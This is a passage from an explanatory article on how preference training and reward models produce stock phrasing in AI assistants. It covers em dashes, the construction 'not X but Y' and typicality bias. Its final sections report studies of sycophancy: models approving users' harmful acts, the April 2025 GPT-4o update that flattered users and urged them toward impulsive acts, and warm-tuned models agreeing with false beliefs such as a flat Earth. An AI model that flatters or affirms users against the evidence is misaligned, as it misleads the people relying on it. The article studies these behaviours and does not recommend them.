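Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 52.4% chance of winning from Juzek and Ward's result gives δ = log(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.96), or about 2.6, so a phrase found in 1% of answers would end up in about 2.6%. With β = 0.03, the odds rise about 25-fold and the same phrase would reach about 20%. With β = 0.01, it would appear in more than 99% of answers. Developers use β values in this range. Meta set β to 0.1 for Llama 3, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports tuning DPO with values from 0.01 to 0.3.

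These figures are illustrative. In practice, training stops short of the best possible policy, and a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. The calculation also assumes that a single phrase gives a text the same advantage that Juzek and Ward measured for texts full of marker words.

At Meta's setting, the predicted rise is 2.6-fold, far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Supervised fine-tuning could account for some of the gap. Repeated training could account for more, because the multipliers compound if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Three rounds of 2.6-fold increases would produce a rise of about 18-fold.

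The formula for matched pairs is a special case of a more general result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this kind of training changes the frequency of any trait an answer can have. If the trait is simply whether an answer contains a phrase, the change in its share of answers is

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the phrase's share of the reference model's answers, and m₁, m₀ and Z are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with the phrase, answers without it, and all answers. The phrase spreads whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model never writes the phrase, p is zero and training has nothing to amplify, just as the Harvard students couldn't reward adverbs that their speakers never said. The averages cover answers as the model writes them, so m₁ can also be larger merely because the phrase tends to appear in good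 answers.

Shapira and colleagues also show that a phrase can win most comparisons and still become rarer. Suppose ten equally likely versions of an answer contain a phrase, and raters compare each with the same plain version. They prefer each of the first nine to the plain version 60% of the time, but the tenth is so grating that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The phrase therefore wins 54% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the first nine each score 0.41 above the plain version and the tenth scores 4.6 below it. The average is about −0.09, so light training would make the phrase less common. Strong training could reverse this, because it weights answers by an exponential of their score, which favors the highest-scoring ones.

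Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on one trait, agreement with users' mistakes. They sorted prompts by whether a reward model scored agreement above correction, then had the reward model pick the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher than correction and less common on the others.

### When reward models exaggerate

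The calculation so far assumes that the reward model copies raters' taste accurately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Comparing long answers with short ones wouldn't have isolated the effect of length, because long answers often contain more information. In one example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Since rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, the model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. They made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgments per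 pair, and took the majority view. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models also judged the same kind of pairs.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The strong preference for lists isn't necessarily a fault, since people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement rate across the five features was 39.4%.

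The researchers also calculated how closely each feature correlated with the choices, on a scale from −1 (always avoided) to +1 (always chosen). The average was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so people slightly avoided features that the model tended to reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 comparisons from the training data for all four reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference similar to the one Juzek and Ward found. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with other qualities raters like, such as expertise. A reward model that learns this correlation can reward jargon even when the expertise is missing. This would explain why people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where it came without those other qualities, than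 raters had in the training data.

The same team tried to repair the reward models. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to still score the original winner higher, mixing in some ordinary comparisons so that the training data wouldn't be entirely artificial. The average conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same.

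Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Conflict over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and conflict over agreement with the user rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The added examples always put the feature in the losing answer, which trains the reward model to penalize it everywhere. That helps with vagueness, which people rarely want, but it overcorrects where the reward model already favored the feature no more than people did. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether an assistant trained on the corrected scores would use less jargon.

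Sometimes the "preferred" answers don't reflect any human choice. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs for OLMo 3's DPO stage simply treat an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. DPO then favours whatever distinguishes the larger model's answers, including any stock phrases. An assistant may therefore use a stock phrase that no rater ever preferred.

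### A pull towards the familiar

Raters may also prefer wording simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting skew in preference data "typicality bias". They use it to explain mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, about coffee that got mugged.

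They measure familiarity by how probable an answer is under a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text. They then treat the reward as the sum of the answer's real usefulness, a bonus for familiarity, and noise:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε

If α is zero, familiarity adds nothing to an answer's rating. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, and they estimated α at 0.57 when they measured probability with one base model and 0.65 with another. But because the pairs were matched only on correctness, the more probable answers may also have been clearer, in which case some of this "bias" is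 a reasonable preference for clear writing.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so training raises each one's old probability to the power γ. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the reference model uses two equally good openings 60% and 40% of the time, training raises the odds of the more common one from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so it ends up in about 94% of answers. This too is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

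Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, favors phrases that are already common, so it poorly explains "nuanced". Llama Base used that word about once in a million words or less, so the bias should have made it even rarer. More likely, raters liked the word itself, it tended to appear in answers that were good in other ways, or the model may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples. Typicality bias is more likely to explain an ordinary opening such as "There are several reasons".

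Parikh's results partly support the typicality bias theory. Among the leading answers to each request, the base models already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. But most of the shift toward the favourite happened during supervised fine-tuning, while typicality bias is supposed to work through preference data.

More data won't remove the bias if the raters really have it, because even a perfect estimate of their preferences would preserve it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, and also finds that collapse isn't inevitable, since some models give answers that are more varied than they should be. Models also retain alternative answers to some extent after training. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer,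 creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

### When readers change their minds

Juzek and Ward found that raters chose the version with more marker words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. An earlier study of theirs had found a similar aversion to "delve". They suggest that the word stood out to raters, and the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* explains that people had come to associate both words with ChatGPT. The researchers hadn't planned to look at "nuanced", and those pairs differed in other words too, so the finding is tentative and worth following up.

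If the lead is right, an old reward model would still favour a phrase that readers now tend to reject. If its raters chose the phrase 52.4% of the time and readers now choose it 46.6% of the time, then with β = 0.1 the old reward model would multiply the phrase's odds by 2.6, while one fitted to today's readers would cut them to about a quarter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related concern, that a reward model can also reflect the state its raters were in while labelling.

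More recent evidence shows that readers don't agree on what sounds like a machine. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026, about half of them with a stated reason. They also surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiastic, promotional language. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that readers often react to a mismatch between the wording and its setting. For example, praise that would be normal in a birthday card can look suspicious in an encyclopedia.

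The editors' explanations also became shorter, and a growing share cited a community noticeboard rather than any feature of the text. The study covers what editors believed and did not check whether a model had written the passages. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags. The study is good evidence that suspicion of certain wording has become routine on Wikipedia, but weak evidence about readers in general.

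Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also change their opinion of it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes writers who had preferred an AI-written passage to a human one. Some questioned their own standards for good writing after learning that AI wrote it. Raters in preference training typically know that a model wrote both answers, so "delve" doesn't change their view of who wrote them. In an email or a job application, the same word may make the reader doubt that the sender wrote it. Raters could therefore keep approving of a word that embarrasses the people who use the assistant.

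Developers can collect new comparisons, and Meta trained Llama 3 mainly on its most recent batches. But a comparison provides evidence about a phrase only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. If a share p of the model's answers contain the phrase, the chance that exactly one of two independent answers contains it is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half of the answers contain it, but only about 2% when 99% do. So once a phrase is common enough to irritate people, raters who compare the model's own answers will seldom get the chance to choose an answer without it.

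## Do assistants use stock constructions where nothing calls for them?

Juzek and Ward counted words without their context, so their counts can't show whether any particular "underscore" was a poor choice. Peng and colleagues collected answers from five commercial models, found the uses of *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y", and judged a sample of them against the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues found that there were still few comparable measurements for the newest models in October 2026.

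### Sorting the uses

An annotator reads the prompt and the whole answer, identifies X and Y, and works through six questions in order. The first three concern errors, and a yes to any of them makes the use defective. Does the sentence make a false claim or contradict itself? Does it attribute X to someone who never held it? Does rejecting X confuse the reader, for example by obscuring what the sentence refers to?

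If the sentence has none of these faults, the annotator checks whether it really replaces X with Y, then whether the context gives a reason to rule out X, and then whether ruling it out tells the reader anything new. The annotator stops at the first "no" and labels the use optional, meaning correct but unneeded. If all three answers are "yes", the use is substantive.

In the server example, "It's not the CPU, it's the disk" is substantive when a colleague has blamed the processor. Before anyone has mentioned the CPU, the sentence fails the fifth question, and Peng and colleagues call it unlicensed. In the closing summary, it fails the sixth question and is redundant. If the CPU were the cause, the sentence would be defective.

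The reason for ruling out X in a "not X but Y" contrast has to come from outside the contrast, or every use would justify itself by mentioning X. But nobody needs to have asserted X. In one answer, a swimmer with a long history of injury gives a victory speech and says that what comes to mind is "not the moment I touched the wall, but every morning of these past years". A new champion would naturally think of the finish, so the annotation counts this as substantive. In another answer, Lionel Messi's World Cup title is said to have come about not because he finally won, but because he had spent more than twenty years earning his redemption. Nothing outside the contrast suggested the first explanation, so this use is unlicensed.

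### How often the models use it

Peng and colleagues gave the models 1,061 Chinese prompts and got 5,285 usable answers. For comparison, they searched about 572,000 characters of human writing, including medical advice, examination answers, student essays and role-played travel enquiries. Across four kinds of task found in both collections, people used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often, from 2.38 times per 10,000 characters for GLM to 8.68 for DeepSeek, with Gemini, GPT and Qwen in between.

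The human rate is based on only 38 uses, just two of them from professional writing, and the people and models were answering different prompts. The true gap may be wider than measured, because the search accepted looser versions of the construction in human text than in the models' answers. The gap probably also depends on genre. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, found that Claude models used a similar English figure of speech more than people did in speeches and less in informal answers.

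The models used the construction without need about half the time, but they seldom misused it. Of the 307 uses they classified, the researchers counted 141 as substantive (45.9%), 162 as optional (52.8%) and four as defective (1.3%).

The 74 unlicensed uses fit the usual complaint about this construction, that it rejects something nobody believes. Redundant uses were slightly more common, at 86. The typical redundant use came 86% of the way through its answer, compared with about a third of the way for the typical substantive use. A third of the redundant uses followed a phrase that signalled a summary. Many unneeded contrasts therefore seem to come from the habit of ending an answer by repeating its main point.

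Human writers also use the construction when they don't need it. Of 33 human uses, 21 were substantive, 11 were optional (33.3%) and one was defective. With so few cases, the true optional share for this kind of writing could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Some of the difference between the models' 52.8% and the humans' 33.3% could also come from how the uses were labelled and reviewed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and people reviewed its labels, while OpenAI's Codex labelled the human uses and nobody reviewed its labels.

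If both percentages are about right and the five models have a similar mix of uses, they produce roughly 4 to 15 times as many optional uses as people do in the same amount of text, and about 2 to 7 times as many substantive ones. Removing every unneeded use would still leave all five models above the human rate. The decision tree can't explain this excess, because it tests whether a correction is called for, and a writer can make the same correction without the stock construction, as in "Your CPU is fine; the disk is slow."

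The labels are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Two annotators with a background in linguistics labelled the same 100 uses and agreed on the main category for 77. Peng and colleagues call this agreement moderate, but they report a Cohen's kappa of only 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The description and the value can't both be right. If the annotators had split the cases about evenly between substantive and optional, 77% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.54, which is moderate, so 0.077 may be a misprint. The printed value would be correct if one category had received about 85% of each annotator's labels. That would be a more serious problem, because the published labels are split almost evenly between the two categories.

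In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied whether unneeded uses bother readers, a question Peng and colleagues didn't ask. They looked at the English phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing, where its rate in 2026 was about seven times the 2019 rate. Two of the researchers labelled 900 uses from the two periods without knowing which paper each came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying, and the other found 8.3% and none. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

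Occasional irritation adds up when a phrase is repeated. Papers from 2026 used "rather than" about eight times on average, and Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of them contained at least one use that would annoy the first annotator, and 42% at least one that would annoy the second. These figures are for an English phrase, so they don't measure how many of the optional Mandarin uses would annoy a reader.

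### Do evaluators care whether it is needed?

Peng and colleagues next tested whether the systems that score answers reward the construction only where it belongs. They made edited copies of each answer. One copy reversed the order ("it's the disk, not the CPU"), and another kept only the positive half ("it's the disk"). Five reward models scored the versions, and two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged them in pairs.

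Where the construction was optional, three of the five reward models scored the original above the reversed copy in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth, ArmoRM, showed the same tendency more weakly, and the fifth, InternLM2, tended to score the reversed copy higher. The first three still tended to score the original higher when the researchers considered only pairs that another model had rated equal in general quality.

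The reversed copy also rejects the CPU, so this test mainly measures a preference for one word order. Deleting the rejected half better tests whether a reward model favours the contrast itself. On pairs of equal quality, three reward models favoured the original over the shortened copy in 68% to 69% of comparisons, and the other two were close to even. These pairs include both needed and unneeded uses of the contrast. The original is also longer, and reward models often favour longer text.

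Zamaraeva and colleagues controlled for length in a similar experiment in English. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" and made two copies of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. Four related reward models scored the originals above the shortened copies, but the replacement clause produced between 54% and 70% of the same gain, so most of the gain came from the added length. The original still scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of sentences, which could be due to the contrast or to what the original clause said.

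The judges' results are clearer. Peng and colleagues put the judges' verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and higher numbers favour the original. Claude averaged 0.630 when the original contained an unlicensed contrast and the copy left out the rejected half, and 0.632 when the contrast was substantive. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly neutral, averaging 0.519 for unlicensed contrasts. Whether the contrast was needed made no measurable difference to either judge's verdicts, although the instructions told both to consider relevance and concision, which an unneeded contrast lacks.

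Claude had also produced the first draft of the labels, so it could sort contrasts by need when it worked through the tree. Its choice between two answers didn't reflect that sorting. Its explanation for the Messi sentence hints at why. It called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but favoured it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". A developer who used these judges to label training comparisons would reward the contrast about equally whether or not it was needed.

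### Where in training the construction becomes common

If evaluators favour a construction, training on their choices should make it more common. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving the same prompts to 12 published versions of small open models from five families. In all five, the version after supervised fine-tuning used the construction more than the base model did. Two families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, also had a version trained with DPO, which used it even more. For Tülu 3, fine-tuning added 0.019 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.154, about eight times as much. For OLMo 2, the increases were 0.077 and 0.124.

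These changes are small, and the models rarely use the construction. Ten of the 12 versions used it less than about half as often as people did, and even the highest rate, 1.41 per 10,000 Chinese characters, was well below that of the lowest commercial model. Some of the increases are also fragile. OLMo 2's increase during fine-tuning becomes a decrease when answers that hit the length limit are excluded, and much of MiMo's rate comes from repetition in part of its output.

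The preference data don't explain the rise under DPO. In an appendix, Peng and colleagues adjusted for answer length and the share of Chinese text. The construction then changed the odds of an answer being preferred by a factor of 0.95 in one dataset and 1.04 in the other, neither distinguishable from no effect. The consistent tilt towards the construction that they report appears only in the unadjusted counts. In about 272,000 comparisons used for Tülu 3, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. In about 377,000 comparisons for OLMo 2, the counts were 253 and 200. A single answer supplied 41 of the 145 uses in Tülu 3's preferred answers.

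English preference data are more mixed. With length held constant, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "not X but Y" raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 25% in HelpSteer3, where people chose, but lowered them by 19% in the Tülu 3 data, where GPT-4o chose. "Rather than" raised the odds in both, by 24% in HelpSteer3 and 9% in Tülu 3.

Tülu 3 also wrote research papers at three stages of its training. "Rather than" appeared in a minority of papers at every stage and was no more common at the end than after fine-tuning. Recent GPT and Claude models used it in nearly every paper. Tülu 3 may have learned from comparisons that did little to encourage the phrase. If so, its results are weak evidence of how commercial models picked up the habit.

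All of this evidence is observational. Peng and colleagues suggest retraining a model from the same starting point with the construction edited into or out of the preference pairs, then measuring how often the model uses it and how often the context calls for it. Nobody has reported results from such an experiment for this construction.

### Em dashes and document formatting

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, suggests that another well-known habit, the frequent use of em dashes, comes from the text that models learn from first. Much of the web's technical writing uses Markdown, which formats plain text with symbols, such as a hash sign for a heading or a hyphen for a bullet point. Freeburg's theory is that a model trained on a lot of Markdown learns to separate ideas with dashes of all kinds. When a user asks for ordinary prose, the model drops the headings and bullets but keeps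 the em dash because it is also normal punctuation.

Freeburg tested 12 models from five companies on essays of about 1,000 words. Most models wrote two essays on each of ten topics, the first without restrictions and the second with an instruction to write flowing paragraphs without Markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. The table gives rates per 1,000 words.

| Model | Em dashes, no restriction | Em dashes, Markdown forbidden | Markdown features, no restriction |
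|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
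| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed all Markdown from the models that had used it, except for a small amount in Claude Haiku 3.5. It cut dashes by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 but by only 14% in GPT-4.1, and the Llama models had used none to begin with. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 used dashes no more often than some human writers do.

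Neither condition in the table forbade dashes. Freeburg describes GPT-4.1's rate of 9.10 as its rate under "explicit suppression", but the instruction in that test didn't mention dashes. A second test, on four models, did forbid them. GPT-4.1 fell from 11.51 without restrictions to 3.86 under the ban, DeepSeek V3 fell from 8.66 to 1.57, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using dashes. The paper's highest figures for GPT-4.1, 14.03 without restrictions and 6.97 under a ban, come from a third test with much longer essays, although Freeburg attributes the 14.03 to the second test.

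Freeburg compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the finished one to see whether the habit exists before fine-tuning. The base model wrote four dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the finished model wrote none in 9,241. If both used dashes equally often, all four would land in the base model's text by chance about 5% of the time. But the finished model also wrote none in about 20,000 words of the first test, so later training probably removed them.

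The base model's rate is weaker evidence for the theory itself. It is less than a sixth of the human average, and a model trained on almost any large collection of English would write an occasional dash. Freeburg needs evidence that Markdown makes models use dashes *more*, and this comparison doesn't provide it.

The survival of dashes also doesn't show where they came from. The instruction banned headers, bullets, bold text and lists. It didn't mention dashes or commas, and a comma that survives isn't a remnant of formatting. Freeburg argues that semicolons and other marks of educated prose don't persist despite the instruction as dashes do, but reports no counts of them.

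The Claude models arguably offer better support. Telling them to avoid Markdown removed most of their dashes too, as one would expect if the two habits were linked, though the request for "flowing prose" might have had the same effect alone. Across the 12 models, those that used more Markdown tended to use more dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57. But almost any result would fit the theory, because one can say that later training amplified the tendency in models that use many dashes and suppressed it in models that use none. Freeburg acknowledges this problem and says a better test would use a model trained on text with very little Markdown.

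### Did people simply like dashes?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a much simpler explanation in an interview clip included in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*: "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". He adds that there are now too many. This is the most direct evidence available about ChatGPT, because it comes from the head of the company that trained it. But the remark was casual, and Altman doesn't say how OpenAI added the dashes or how common they were before.

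The simple explanation accounts for several things that the Markdown theory leaves open. Companies that train on similar web text can end up with very different rates of dashes if their raters, or the people who choose a model's style, have different tastes. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 would make sense if OpenAI decided that users were tired of dashes. The simple explanation could also explain why dashes and Markdown tend to appear together, because a rater who likes well-organised answers may like both.

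Freeburg replies that the two explanations are compatible, since raters can reward a dash only if the model already writes one. That is true, but the model need not have learned dashes from Markdown, since novels, journalism and essays also contain plenty of them. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, suggests that older books are responsible. GPT-3.5 hardly used dashes and GPT-4o used about ten times as many. In the time between the two models, AI companies probably began to scan large numbers of printed books. Dashes peaked in English around 1860, at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades.

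That difference is far too small to explain a tenfold increase. Even a model that copied the punctuation of 1860 would use only about a third more dashes than one that copied modern writing. Some novels come closer, such as *Jane Eyre*, which has about 11 dashes per 1,000 words, close to GPT-4.1's rate. But GPT-4.1 was writing essays on everyday topics, and its prose doesn't otherwise resemble Charlotte Brontë's. Goedecke calls the idea largely speculative and accepts that raters may have found dashes more conversational. He did find evidence against one version of the rater theory, that Nigerian raters rewarded dashes because they are a feature of Nigerian English. Dashes were less than a tenth as common in a collection of Nigerian English as in English generally.

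### Pretraining or reward?

Some experts think models use "it's not X, it's Y" because it is easy to produce when writing one token at a time, rather than because of taste or old books. In the explanation described in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026), "not just" is a safer continuation after "this is" than any particular description, and it lets the model use the obvious word first and the more striking one second. But base models also write one token at a time, and in Peng and colleagues' tests the base version used the Mandarin construction least in every model family. Token-by-token writing might help a model continue the pattern once it has started, but it can't explain on its own why the other versions used the construction more.

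The Mandarin and em dash studies fit the idea that a model first learns a construction from its initial training text, usually at a modest rate, and later training raises or lowers that rate. Fine-tuning and DPO made the Mandarin contrast more common in most of the open models, and Meta's later training apparently removed Llama's few dashes. It is unclear how much of the change comes from reward and how much from imitating example answers, because both studies group several kinds of training together or rely on small differences between stages. The companies whose models have the strongest habits generally don't publish the base versions outsiders would need to measure this.

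A growing share of the web is AI-generated, as Oremus notes, so even a base model would no longer give a clean starting point. A phrase that raters rewarded in 2023 can already be common in the base version of a 2026 model.

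## Do praise, apology and stated confidence still track what they report?

An em dash makes no claim about the world, but "that's an excellent plan" does. Praise reports that something is good, and "you're right" reports that the evidence supports the user. An apology reports a mistake, and "I'm confident" reports that the answer is probably correct. Such a phrase informs the reader only if the assistant uses it more often when the report is true than when it is false. One can put this as a ratio:

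R = share of true cases in which the phrase appears ÷ share of false cases in which it appears

A reader who sees the phrase should multiply the odds that the report is true by R. If R is 1, the phrase doesn't change the odds, as with the over-generous teacher's "excellent".

A low R and a stock phrase are separate problems. Wu and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and reversals under pressure without new evidence. An assistant can open every answer with "great question" and still correct the user's mistake, which is a tic but not sycophancy. It can also endorse a terrible plan without using a stock phrase. Detecting both problems requires counting phrases and checking what the assistant endorses.

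### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) provides the classic evidence that preference training encourages agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, on four kinds of writing task, and all five were sycophantic. In existing comparison data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made the assistants' answers less truthful.

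ChatGPT's users saw a much stronger version in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on the 25th and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

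When users rate an assistant's replies, they are often judging compliments to themselves, whereas a contractor usually reads compliments addressed to somebody else. Training on users' ratings can therefore turn praise into a distorted tact, a report skewed by its effect on the listener, like an angler's exaggerated account of a fish.

It is uncertain how much the buttons contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report a training run that left out only the ratings. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. That fits the ratings explanation but adds no measurement.

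The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though their worries were partly about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision. In this case, a change in how the model talked was a useful clue to a change in what it endorsed, although that may not always be true.

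### Does approval depend on what the user did?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of people's actions. They used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. A language model then judged whether each answer explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

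On average, the models approved in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. One harmful statement was a proposal to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On the ordinary requests, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate was "48% higher".

The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is probably a gap in percentage points. The figures for the three collections are 48, 51 and 47, which average 48.7. An ordinary percentage increase can't be calculated across all three, because the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero. If the figure is a gap in points, the models approved in about 87% of ordinary cases, against 39% for people, which is a far bigger difference than "49% more often" suggests. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers had lost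 the vote, though individual readers may well have sided with some of them.

The Reddit result limits how informative the models' approval can be. Suppose half of the people who bring a quarrel to an assistant are in the right. In the best case, the assistant approves of all of them and of 51% of those in the wrong, so R is 1 ÷ 0.51, or about 2, and approval raises the chance that the user is in the right from 50% to 66%. Finding the real value of R would require the same models' answers to posts whose authors won the vote. Approval is probably at least slightly related to merit, since the models approved of forged signatures less often than of everyday plans, but those collections differ in many other ways.

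The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that took their side or didn't. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the model had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received its approval.

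Participants nonetheless rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". A developer who optimised for any of those ratings would reward approval that made people less likely to repair a quarrel. But the experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as quiet approval, which suggests that an assistant can endorse someone without using any phrase a word count would find.

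One of the experiments tested the effects of approval and tone separately. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Approval raised their sense of being in the right by about two points. The style made no significant difference to that judgment or to their willingness to make amends, so approval did about as much harm in a neutral tone as in a warm one.

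### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer affects the accuracy of its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy, informality and validation, while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites and asked them questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

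The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise at 7.4 points. The range in their abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above that average, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

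When users stated a wrong belief, the error rate of the models trained to be warm was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 when they did neither. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* illustrates this with a user who feels down and says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and says "You're right". The team's summary of the paper gives another example, in which a warm model calls coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack instead of rejecting the myth that it helps.

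The user's mood affected the gap between warm and original models even when the user stated no belief. Sadness widened the gap from 7.4 points to 11.9, and deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.2. A user's sadness is a good reason to say "I'm sorry to hear that", but it has no bearing on whether a factual claim is true. In the warm models, "you're right" had become partly a response to how the user felt, so it was a less reliable sign that the evidence supported the user.

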